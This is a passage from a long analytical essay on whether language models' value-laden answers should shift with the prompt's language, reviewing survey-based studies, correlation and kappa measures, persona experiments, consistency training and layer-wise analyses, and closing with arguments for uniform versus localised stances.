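A bilingual person may read a question in Spanish and think about it in English without the researcher knowing. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most studies of models also fail to separate the effects of the two languages. But when a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can choose each language separately and see which one changes the answer, which is difficult to do with people.

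Other parts of the analogy don't hold. A woman who speaks Spanish with her family and English at work has lived by the norms of both groups. In a Spanish interview, she may think of her relatives, or of what a Spanish-speaking interviewer expects to hear, and her answers in both languages can be sincere. A model has no such experience and belongs to neither community, so we can't defend a change in its stance, as we might defend hers, by saying that both answers reflect how it has lived.

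Even in people, a language effect can be undesirable when the translation is accurate. Costa and colleagues write that a decision about sacrificing one man to save five should not depend on whether the language is native or foreign, as long as people understand the problem. The same standard is reasonable for a model. If a model recommended the sacrifice more readily in Swahili only because it had learned from fewer Swahili texts, Swahili speakers would get worse advice even with a good translation.

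## Comparing a model's shift with differences between populations

Bilingual people sometimes answer more like native speakers of the language they are using, and we can check whether a model does the same. Germans agree more often than Britons that work is a duty towards society. If a model also agrees more readily in German than in English, and its answers to many other items shift in the same direction as the difference between the two populations, chance would be a poor explanation. If the shifts are unrelated to the differences between Germans and Britons, the claim that the model has adapted to German culture loses its main support.

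### A measure of the match

For each item *i*, let *m*ᵢ be the model's average answer in German minus its average answer in English, and *h*ᵢ the average answer in Germany minus the average answer in Britain. The correlation between the two, over all items, is

*r* = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) / √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² × Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²],

where *m̄* and *h̄* are the averages over items. It is 1 if the model's shifts follow the human differences exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because *r* ignores how large the shifts are, we also need a comparison of size:

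size ratio = average of |*m*ᵢ| / average of |*h*ᵢ|.

The next table applies both measures to two invented models, with answers on a five-point scale.

| Item | People, Germany minus Britain | Model A, German minus English | Model B, German minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is a duty towards society | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Work should come before spare time | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Children must care for ill parents | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
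| Having children is a duty to society | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Competition is good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with people | | 0 | 0.95 |
| Size ratio | | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Model A's answers change by a full point on four of the five items, more than three times as much as the two populations differ. But two of these changes go in the right direction and two in the wrong one, so the correlation is 0. Model B's answers change only half as much as the populations differ, but in almost the right pattern. A study that measured only the size of the language effect would find a large effect for Model A and a small one for Model B.

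Adding half a point to every German answer would leave *r* unchanged, so some items should be worded in the opposite direction. Five items are also far too few, because a correlation across five items has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.41 across 23.

A low correlation doesn't reveal why the model's answers changed. Even a real difference in stance may have nothing to do with the population.

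### Large shifts, weak match

*LLMs and Cultural Values* comes close to running this test on a large scale. The study collected 332,640 answers from ten models from 2024 in eleven languages. It used 63 items, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire, and paired each language with one country or region, such as Hindi with India and Arabic with Egypt.

The researchers asked every item in four ways. Three of the prompts were in the local language. One gave the model no role, one instructed it to reply "from the perspective of a human", and one specified a culture, such as the perspective of an Indian person. The fourth prompt also specified the culture but was in English. The researchers excluded the no-role answers from most of the analysis because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as very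 important and sometimes as not at all important, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need any.

For each question, the researchers correlated the models' average answers for the eleven countries with those of residents. The idea is the same as in the measure above, except that this correlation covers one question across many countries instead of many questions across one pair. The table also gives the spread of the answers across countries (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Among people, this spread was 0.21 on the World Values Survey items.

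| Prompt | Spread, World Values Survey | Match with people, World Values Survey | Match with people, Hofstede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, stated culture | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, stated culture | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language moved the answers nearly as much as naming a culture did, but the answers matched people only about half as well on the World Values Survey and much less than half as well on Hofstede's dimensions. Naming the culture in the local language produced a worse match than naming it in English. The researchers conclude that the variation due to language is largely unrelated to the variation among people and can even obscure the useful variation. We would expect these results if changing the language mostly added translation artefacts and changes in answering habits.

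These figures are averages over models and questions. With only eleven countries, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so results for one model on one question are unreliable. The ordering of the three prompts is more convincing because it held on both questionnaires and across models.

The models' answers also covered too narrow a range on moral questions. People's average rating of how justifiable abortion is, on a scale from 1 to 10, ranged from 2.06 in Egypt to 7.64 in the Netherlands. The models' averages over the three prompts were also lowest for Egypt and highest for the Netherlands, but ranged only from 4.73 to 6.59, a third as wide a range. On some questions, the models' answers barely varied. They put protecting the environment before economic growth in 98% of their answers, although more than half of respondents in Egypt, Japan, Russia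 and the United States chose growth.

Naming a culture in the prompt can also make a model's answers match survey responses less closely, because the answers may reflect a stereotype of that culture more than the survey results. In the survey, 25% of Japanese respondents listed hard work among the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share of any country in the study. The models listed it in 51% of their answers when prompted in Japanese, and in 72% or 73% when the prompt asked for a Japanese perspective.

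### A high score in the wrong test

The same study also reports figures that look much better, but they compare answers rather than shifts. The correlation between the models' answers to 23 questions and those of people in the matching country was 0.76 for German prompts and 0.84 for Dutch ones. The correlation with Germans' answers was still 0.69 when the models answered in Arabic and 0.81 when they answered in Chinese, so the German language can't be the reason for the good match.

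To see the effect of language, we can compare the match for a country in its own language with the average match for that country in the other ten.

| Country | Match in its own language | Gain over other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | +0.15 |
| United States | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| Germany | 0.76 | +0.02 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | +0.13 |
| India | 0.25 | +0.17 |
| Russia | 0.23 | −0.10 |

Of the six countries, India has the second-lowest match and the largest gain. Germany has a high match, but asking in German contributed almost nothing to it. Asking in Russian made the models' answers less like those of Russians. Averaged over all eleven countries, changing the language alone raised the match by 0.08, while naming the culture raised it by 0.16 in either language.

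Whatever the prompt, the models' answers generally stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This was also true of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the French model Mistral. Japan's place in this group is less surprising given that Japanese respondents' average answers to these questions resemble those of the other three countries. A model that gave secular and tolerant answers would match all four countries, so a good match with one of them isn't necessarily due to training on text from that country.

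The resemblance between these countries also makes it hard to say which population's values a model's answers reflect. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models answering in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese were closer to local values or to American ones. It compared three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Five of the six models were closer to American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, however, answers to Dutch prompts matched Dutch values slightly better (0.84) than American ones (0.81). The two studies used different models, questions and methods, and when two populations are so similar, any of these differences could change which one a model appears closer to.

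### How noise lowers the match

Rystrøm and colleagues asked the models to imagine surveying, for example, ten random people on a topic and to report the replies. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. This let the researchers compare the share in favour with the share in a real population without mentioning a country in the prompt. The method captures the opinions a model attributes to people when it writes in Danish, which may differ from the stance it expresses when a Dane asks for its own view.

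The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. The figures come from slightly different calculations, but another country's answers would apparently have been a better guide to Danish opinion than those of any of the six models.

Much of this was due to inconsistency. The researchers repeated the same topics with differently worded prompts and correlated the two sets of results. Repeated samples of survey respondents from one country correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The models' correlations were lower, particularly outside English. A model's self-consistency also predicted its match with people better than its language skills did. Gemma models with higher scores on language tests matched people better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the match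 got worse as scores rose. Each family had only three models, which is too few to establish a trend.

A standard formula in psychometrics shows how strongly inconsistency can limit the match:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of model × consistency of human data).

If a model's consistency is 0.4 and that of the human data is 0.8, even a perfect match would appear as a correlation of √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57. A weak correlation may therefore mean either that the model's stance doesn't follow the population's or that we have measured it badly. The problem is worse for shifts than for single answers, because a difference between two noisy scores contains the errors of both. Auditors should report how well a model's shifts correlate with its own shifts in a repeated run, because comparing them with people's is pointless if the two runs barely correlate.

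### Judgments collected in each language

The studies so far compare answers to translated questions. *One Model, Many Morals* includes a test that largely avoids translation. It used moral dilemmas from UniMoral, a collection for which people wrote the scenarios and chose between two actions separately in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers gave 13 open models 194 dilemmas per language and compared each model's choices with the majority choice among people using that language.

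They scored the match with the weighted F1 score. For each of the two options, F1 combines precision (how often people had chosen the option when the model did) with recall (how often the model chose it when people had):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weighted score averages the two results according to how often people chose each option. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing at random. The averages over the 13 models were as follows.

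| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

A mistranslated dilemma can't explain the low Hindi score, because nobody translated the Hindi dilemmas. Translation may still have played a small part, since the researchers had to write the surrounding instructions in each language. The pattern also can't be explained by the models adopting Arabic speakers' values in Arabic and Hindi speakers' values in Hindi, because they would then have scored well in both languages, however much the two groups disagreed.

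One remaining explanation is that the models took much the same stance in every language. Their choices in English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9% to 13% of cases, yet they matched people's choices clearly less well in Spanish and Russian than in English. That would happen if speakers of the three languages judged some dilemmas differently and the models' choices didn't reflect those differences.

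This doesn't explain the Hindi average, which is well below the score for guessing. The results for individual models are more revealing.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The two Llama models matched Hindi speakers about as well as English speakers, so the Hindi judgments can't simply be too inconsistent for a model to match. The Gemma score of 0.13 is too low to come from random guessing, but an answering habit could produce it. Suppose a model always picks the same option, and people picked that option in a share *p* of the dilemmas. Its precision is then *p* and its recall 1, while the other option scores 0, so the weighted score is

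2*p*² / (1 + *p*).

With *p* = 0.29, this is 0.13. The same value appears four times in the Arabic and Hindi results, as we would expect if several models kept giving one fixed answer. Replies that the software couldn't read could also be the cause. The instructions required a strict format, and in an example from another dataset, a model's Hindi reply contained no usable decision.

Weak comprehension, fixed answers and unreadable replies are failures of the model or the test, not signs of a Hindi moral outlook. It is therefore worth checking that a model scores at least as well as guessing before comparing its values with anyone's.

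The study also used a set of dilemmas that Chinese researchers had written and Chinese annotators had judged. If Chinese prompts gave models a more Chinese outlook, the models should have scored highest on this set when prompted in Chinese. They averaged 0.46 with Chinese prompts and about 0.51 with either English or Russian prompts. However, all three averages are so close to what guessing would produce that they provide little evidence about culture.

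A further analysis tested whether the values of the people who judged each UniMoral dilemma predicted the models' choices. Care, which psychologists often regard as the most widely shared moral value, did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. No value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

### When language alone produces the right pattern

Changing the prompt's language sometimes shifts a model's answers in the same direction as the difference between populations. The clearest case in *LLMs and Cultural Values* is a question about the importance of religion, where 1 means very important and 4 means not at all important. With no culture named in the prompt, the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese. The human averages were 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. Across all eleven languages, the correlation between model and human answers averaged 0.55.

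A translation error is an unlikely cause of such a large difference on such a simple question. Not every model showed this pattern. GPT-4o went from 1.11 in Arabic to 4.00 in Chinese, while DeepSeek rated religion as slightly less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00). Religion may also be an especially easy case, because countries differ greatly on it and texts in Arabic and Chinese presumably discuss it in very different ways. The average correlation was −0.24 on whether the world is better off because of science and technology, a question on which populations differ less.

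The shift that Lu, Song and Zhang found between English and Chinese prompts also fits the human pattern. But with only two languages, each measure has just one human difference to match, and a random shift would go in the same direction half the time. The result would be stronger if Japanese and Korean prompts moved the models the same way as Chinese prompts, and German and French prompts did not. Without such a comparison, we can't tell a Chinese cultural pattern from a general effect of prompting in a language other than English.

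UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) covers more languages. As *LLMs and Cultural Values* summarises it, Cahyawijaya and colleagues listed 87 human values and had language models write questions whose answers depend on them. They put the questions to models in 25 languages and converted the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers got similar numbers. Each language had a distinct profile, and the distances between the profiles correlated with differences between human populations.

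This is a looser test than comparing shifts item by item. If a model's answers in Danish and Swedish are close together, the reason could be that Danes and Swedes are similar or that their languages are. UniVaR relied on automatic translation, which may well make similar choices in related languages. Neighbouring countries often have both related languages and similar values, so the distances between a model's answers could match those between populations even if the model had learned nothing about values. A better test would compare pairs in which the languages and the values are not both similar, such as Finnish and Swedish, which are unrelated languages from neighbouring countries with much in common.

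### Objections to using populations as a standard

A country's average may describe hardly anyone who lives there. If half the people choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as in a country where everybody chooses 3. A model that moved to 3 would match both averages, but in the first country it would agree with nobody. Rystrøm and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing the share of people in favour, but they concede that the national level may be too coarse. *LLMs and Cultural Values* equates culture with country and likewise calls this a gross simplification.

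Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the model's shift with differences between groups within a country as well as differences between countries. Suppose a model's shift from English to German matches the difference between young and old Britons as closely as it matches the difference between Britons and Germans. The match with Germany is then no evidence that the model has learned anything specifically German.

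A more technical objection is that the human scores may themselves fail measurement invariance, which would make the differences we want the model to match unreliable. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge this doubt about the World Values Survey. If a model were given the faulty Vietnamese item on military rule from 2001 and approved, as nearly all respondents did, it would match the population, but both results would be artefacts of the translation. If it were given a corrected translation and rejected military rule, it would wrongly appear to fail.

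*LLMs and Cultural Values* has a similar problem with its item on casual sex, which produced one of the best matches from language alone, at 0.62. The researchers themselves read the official German version as asking about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one as asking about sex outside a formal relationship. They kept these versions, so the German respondents and the models read the same narrower question. This could make their answers shift in the same direction even if the models had no German outlook.

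Researchers can check whether a match depends on shared translation errors by repeating the test with a new translation or without the suspect items. They can also limit the comparison to pairs of countries and constructs that passed an invariance test, though this may leave few items.

Comparing shifts at least avoids the false matches that can occur when a model tends to choose the midpoint. If it picks the midpoint in every language, its answers don't shift, so they can't appear to follow a cultural difference.

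A model's answer can match the majority view without being right. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents in Egypt gave an average of 3.87 for how justifiable it is for parents to beat their children, while the models averaged 1.76 when the prompt was in Arabic or named that culture. The models would have matched the respondents better if they had been more tolerant of beating. *LLMs and Cultural Values* treats a closer match as the goal only when the prompt asks for a culture's perspective, and *One Model, Many Morals* warns against treating agreement with a community as proof of a single correct position for it. A model that doesn't follow the Egyptian average on this item describes Egyptian opinion inaccurately, which is a fault in a simulated survey but not necessarily in advice to a parent.

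## Whether the language of a prompt identifies the user's culture

Comparing a model's Arabic answers with Egyptians' opinions reveals little about how well the model serves its users, unless the people who write to it in Arabic tend to think like Egyptians. Researchers often make this kind of assumption. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on the cultural abilities of language systems, found that 72.8% of the papers it reviewed used language as their main stand-in for culture.

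Anyone who wants a model's stance to follow the language relies on a similar assumption. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The language of a prompt indicates the user's culture.
2. The user's culture indicates which answer the user would find apt.
3. So the answer should follow the language.

There is good reason to expect a link between language and culture in a model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) argues that texts in a culture's main language probably contain knowledge about that culture that is rarer in other languages. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that eight models answered questions about Indonesian culture better in Indonesian than in English, by an average of 15.7 percentage points. This result shows that Indonesian prompts help a model find facts about Indonesia, but it doesn't show that the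 person asking is Indonesian, because the questions themselves were already about the country.

### When the language is a poor guide

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. If a quarter of a chatbot's Spanish prompts came from Mexico, more than from any other country, Mexico would be the best single guess for where a prompt came from. But a model that adapted every Spanish answer to Mexico would have the wrong country for three prompts in four.

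Arabic is harder still to match to one culture, because it is an official language in more than twenty states. *LLMs and Cultural Values* paired it with Egypt, while a study described below paired it with Algeria. In *The Alignment Veto*, models distinguished less between 14 Arabic-speaking countries when prompted in Arabic than in English. Their answers for these countries were identical on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

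One culture can also use several languages, which *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) gives as a reason not to treat language as a proxy for culture. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, where Luxembourgish, French and German are all official and laws are written in French. The same person there might ask about a contract in French and about dinner in Luxembourgish, without any change in their culture.

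Some people write prompts in a language that is not their own. A nurse who has moved from Manila to Hamburg may use German with a chatbot. Her use of German is good evidence of which labour law applies to her, but poor evidence of what she thinks she owes her parents. A translator may write in Japanese because she needs a text for Japanese readers, in which case their culture matters more than hers. A student in Leeds who is practising Spanish may ask in Spanish whether to contradict her manager, even though the manager is also in Leeds.

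An accent can supply some of the missing information when a user speaks, but not when the user writes, as the nurse does in German. *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on spoken English questions about eight Asian countries. Qwen was more accurate when the questions were in a local accent than in standard English for six of the countries, and Gemini was for five.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the question. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) studies units of measurement because countries standardise them. A French user almost certainly wants an oven temperature in Celsius. It is much harder to predict from her nationality whether she thinks work is a duty, since a country's average may describe few of its people. And someone who asks for advice about an arranged marriage may already know what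 her neighbours think and want to hear something else.

Experts disagree, even in medicine, about how far answers should adapt to the user's culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists consistently favoured adapting answers, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues add that language serves as the default cultural clue "by necessity rather than by design", because prompts often contain no other clue.

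### Language alone and a stated country

Models often fail to adapt to a user's culture when the language of the prompt is the only clue to it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are. It answered "orange", although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". They call adapting to the language alone implicit localisation, and adapting to a stated country explicit localisation.

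Researchers tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali to measure the gap in performance between prompts that state the user's country and prompts where language is the only clue. Each question offered an American answer and a local one, such as "George" and "Sergey" as common names, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the answers. With language as the only clue, Gemma 2 9B chose the answer that fitted the country 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", it did so 86% to 91% of the time. Larger models generally had a smaller gap.

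When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to choose on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. These refusals lower its score, but they are reasonable when someone asks for a common name "here" without saying where that is.

A much smaller hint than "I live in Turkey" can be enough. When Veselovsky and colleagues put one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank sharply. Miao's team tried similar hints in conversations, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The better models identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. They used the country's units much less reliably. Instructing them to work out the user's background before answering largely solved this for the larger models.

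However, when models wrote short stories, stating the country made the stories more alike, and a language model judged them more stereotyped.

### Keeping the user fixed

Once a prompt states who the user is, the language adds little. If the user is British, then

*P*(British culture | stated identity, language) ≈ *P*(British culture | stated identity),

whether the prompt is in English or in Spanish. This suggests an experiment, the fixed-persona comparison. Researchers state who the user is, change only the language, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, on a matter where the stated identity settles what is relevant, the language has overridden what the prompt stated.

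The condition about relevance matters because a British user who asks in Spanish for a good novel may want to read it in Spanish, so a Spanish author would be a suitable suggestion. The comparison doesn't rule out translation artefacts, because the wording of the question changes even though the persona stays the same.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) applied the comparison to advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. Each prompt stated the user's country, for example "I am from India", and was written in either English or that country's language. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 points was not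 statistically significant.

These shifts are small, and neither of the significant ones would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three models. The two judges' scores also correlated at only 0.575. If the shifts are real, a faulty translation probably doesn't fully explain them, because all three models received the same translations and a fault would tend to shift their answers in the same direction. Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's reliance on the declared country as a form of sycophancy. But if the user's country matters to the question, a model should rely on what the user has said about it rather than on the language of the prompt.

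### Shakespeare or Cervantes

A larger study, *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026), uses questions about everyday life. As an illustration, it describes a model that names Shakespeare to a British user in English and Cervantes to the same user in Spanish. Its data pair English with the United States, Spanish with Mexico and Arabic with Algeria, and also cover Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.

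The test set has 391 multiple-choice items in each of the eight languages. A typical question is "What is the most popular sport?", and its four options are answers that people in different countries gave. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to remove country names from the questions and translate the options.

They measured agreement between the languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

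κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of language pairs with the same answer. If a model answers "football" in six of eight languages and "baseball" in the other two, 15 + 1 = 16 of the 28 pairs agree, or 57%. If it uses the four answer letters equally often overall, chance agreement is 25%. With the same split on every question, κ would be (0.57 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.43. Splits of five to three would give 0.29, and splits of seven to one would give 0.67. A model that always chose option B would have an observed agreement of 100% but a κ of 0. An unusable answer counts as disagreeing with all the others.

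The table shows κ before and after the researchers trained the models to be more consistent. The persona figures are averages over eight nationalities.

| Model | No persona, before | No persona, after | Persona, before | Persona, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.618 | 0.664 |

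The low agreement in the first column is not necessarily a fault. Those prompts gave no persona, so the language was the models' only clue to the user's culture, and Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to it is often appropriate in that case. The fixed-persona comparison is in the column for personas before training, where the prompts told the model, for example, that it was a person from Mexico and should answer according to Mexican norms. That should have made the language almost irrelevant, but agreement rose by less than 0.04.

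Some of the remaining disagreement is probably unrelated to culture. Without a persona, Qwen scored 0.461 across English, Chinese and Spanish but only 0.271 across the other five languages, which have less training text. In a check of 240 samples, 7% also had discrepancies in their translated options.

A model can have high agreement without following the persona, as when the Mexican user gets American answers in every language. Correcting only that model's Spanish answers would lower agreement but serve the user better. The researchers therefore also counted how often the answers matched the persona's country. Before training, the match rate was 42% for Qwen, 50% for Llama and 58% for Gemma. Guessing among the four options would give roughly 25%.

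### Training towards the majority answer

The researchers ask the model a question in all eight languages and take its most common answer as the target, provided that at least two languages share it and there is no tie. They then train the model to prefer that answer in every language. Where the model had answered differently, they mark its original answer as the worse one.

This raised κ by 0.07 to 0.10 without a persona, but by only 0.05 to 0.09 with one, the case that motivated the study. The improvement carried over to questions without answer options, where κ for Gemma rose from 0.237 to 0.283.

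Llama's results show that agreement alone is not a sufficient measure. With a persona, its κ rose from 0.424 to 0.473, but the share of answers that matched the persona fell from 50% to 43%, and it answered fewer questions about specific countries correctly. A variant with several changes, including weighting each language's vote by the model's confidence, recovered most of both losses.

The majority answer is not necessarily right. If a model answers "football" in five languages and "baseball" in three, the vote reflects its training data and the choice of languages, not the needs of any user. The vote can also favour a dominant culture. American answers were up to 4.1 percentage points more common among the training targets than among the original models' test answers. This tilt did not carry over to the trained models, as no country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points.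 But a developer could choose a different target and use the same method to impose one culture's answers on every language.

Resck and colleagues warn of this misuse and recommend consistency training only where an explicit persona defines the expected culture. Their own training questions don't seem to meet that condition, because they name neither a country nor a persona. The method therefore teaches a model to disregard the prompt's language when that language may be its best clue to the user's culture. Training on prompts that include a persona, with the answer from the persona's country as the target, would fit the recommendation better.

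### Where the language affects the answer

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which revises a numerical representation of the text. Researchers can compare, read or replace these representations to find where the prompt's language starts to influence the answer.

*Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal features Gemma 2 2B used for cultural questions and how these features influenced one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths for Spanish questions about Spain and about Mexico overlapped by 0.60, while the paths for questions about Mexico in Spanish and in English overlapped by about 0.03. The paths therefore seem to depend far more on language than on culture, but two paths can overlap very little and still lead to the same answer, because much of a model's work consists of reading and writing the language. *Tracing Multilingual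 Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that the early and late layers of a small Llama model were specific to the language, while the middle layers were largely shared.

Studies that track a model's answer from layer to layer find that the prompt's language affects it only in the later layers. Resck's team converted the representation at each layer directly into a choice among the answer options. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers typical of the prompt language's country became much more common around layers 22 to 25 of 32. Agreement between languages also rose sharply there, presumably because the choices at earlier layers were close to random. In Gemma 2 27B, the change came in layers 30 to 35 of 46.

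Veselovsky's team replaced the model's representation of an English question with its representation of the Russian version. In Gemma 2 9B, this could produce the Russian answer to the English question, mainly when done between layers 23 and 30 of 42. Inserting the representation of a prompt that named the country had a stronger effect in the same layers.

Information about the country is present much earlier. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 22 countries a statement came from, using the representations in Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored above 30% at every layer, compared with 4.5% for chance. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to describe in words what each layer represents. For English questions, the descriptions mentioned the topic first, then the culture, then the answer. The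 right culture tended to appear later if it was less well represented. For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions referred to Japan for several layers before referring to Korea.

The prompt's language and a stated country seem to affect the answer at the same late stage, which could explain why a Spanish prompt can override a British persona. None of these experiments replaced representations when the two conflicted. Resck and colleagues recommend this as the next step towards finding the cause.

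## Which values may differ between languages

If a model's English and German answers still differ after a new translation, a change of answer format, repeated runs and a stated persona, they probably differ in stance. None of these checks can show whether the stance should differ. That depends first on the kind of question the user asked.

Many questions about local rules and customs don't name the place they are about. "How old do you have to be to buy beer?" has no answer until we know the country, and the language may be the model's only clue to it, often a poor one. Once the user adds "in Mexico", the answer should be the same in English and in Spanish. If a model answers a question about local rules or customs differently in two languages, it has usually assumed two different places. Users can spot a wrong assumption more easily if the model names the place its answer applies to.

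Facts that hold everywhere leave no such gap to fill. A vaccine can't be safe in English and dangerous in German.

Contested values are harder, because adding a place to the question changes what it is about. "Is work a duty towards society?" is about what people owe one another, whereas "Do Germans think work is a duty towards society?" is about opinion. A model can report in any language that about three-quarters of Germans think so, but that doesn't answer the first question. The dispute over localisation is mainly about value questions like the first, which stay open after the user has supplied every missing detail.

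Almost everybody claims to agree on certain value questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. Few people want a model to answer these differently in different languages, but people disagree about which questions belong in this group.

### The case for the same stance in every language

The simplest argument for consistency across languages is that people who ask the same question in the same circumstances should get the same answer, and the language they write in does not by itself change their circumstances. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar rule. A model that gives a proof full marks when the student is called Mike should do the same when the student is called Maria.

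A model can also treat language groups unequally by refusing to answer more often in some languages than in others. For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected 699 statements in five languages from governments, news agencies and other authoritative sources, on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy. Chat models more often refused to respond to statements that were in English or had been translated.

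Equal treatment allows a model to guess from a user's language where they live, but not to apply a separate morality in each language. A person who writes in German, for example, is likely to live under German law. The law, rather than the language, then justifies a different answer, so the model should drop the difference as soon as the user mentions living in Chile.

A second argument is based on honesty. If a model tells English speakers that adults have no duty to look after their parents, but tells Chinese speakers that they do, it contradicts itself. Since neither answer is qualified, each group will assume its answer applies to everyone, and at least one group is misled. A moral relativist would object that both answers can be right within their own cultures. In that case, the honest answer includes that qualification, as in "by the standards of most Chinese families, yes", and the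 model can give the same answer in English.

The accountability argument starts from the fact that someone who reads only Spanish can't compare her answers with those that English speakers get. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, the two ways in which dissatisfied customers discipline a company. Customers can leave or complain, but they do neither about a difference they can't observe. Regulators, benchmark designers and academic auditors work almost entirely in English. Even a study that drew conclusions about Brazil put its questions in English. Checking a model's political answers costs money, so a company has most reason to spend it on the languages that outsiders examine.

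That last step is a conjecture. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not observe how companies divide their efforts, and they accept that differences in training data or users could produce the same gaps. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that step, because users can't protest against a difference they can't see, whatever its cause.

A critic might reply that accountability requires openness, not uniformity, since a newspaper can print different regional editions as long as anyone can buy them all. I think this is right in principle, but a chatbot's answers are private and vary from one run to the next. A company that wanted different stances in different languages would have to publish the intended differences and let outsiders test for others. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, which announces the document that guides the training of its Claude models, makes a related argument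 that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. But the document itself, *Claude’s constitution*, admits that Claude may not always live up to it, so publishing can't replace testing in each language. A uniform policy is easier to check, because any bilingual user who notices a change of stance has found an error.

### The case for local answers

Communities are entitled to live by their own norms, at least where these do no serious harm, and treating every unfamiliar custom as a mistake shows them little respect. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates this with a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A model should explain why many communities value the jirga and that some rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds, rather than reply that modern courts should replace it. An answer in Pashto could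 leave out the definition, since most readers would know what a jirga is, but it should keep both the praise and the criticism.

Local answers can also be more useful. Someone thinking of refusing an arranged marriage needs to know what consequences she may face where she lives. A supporter of consistency can agree, because these consequences are part of her circumstances, and the advice should be the same if she describes the same family in another language.

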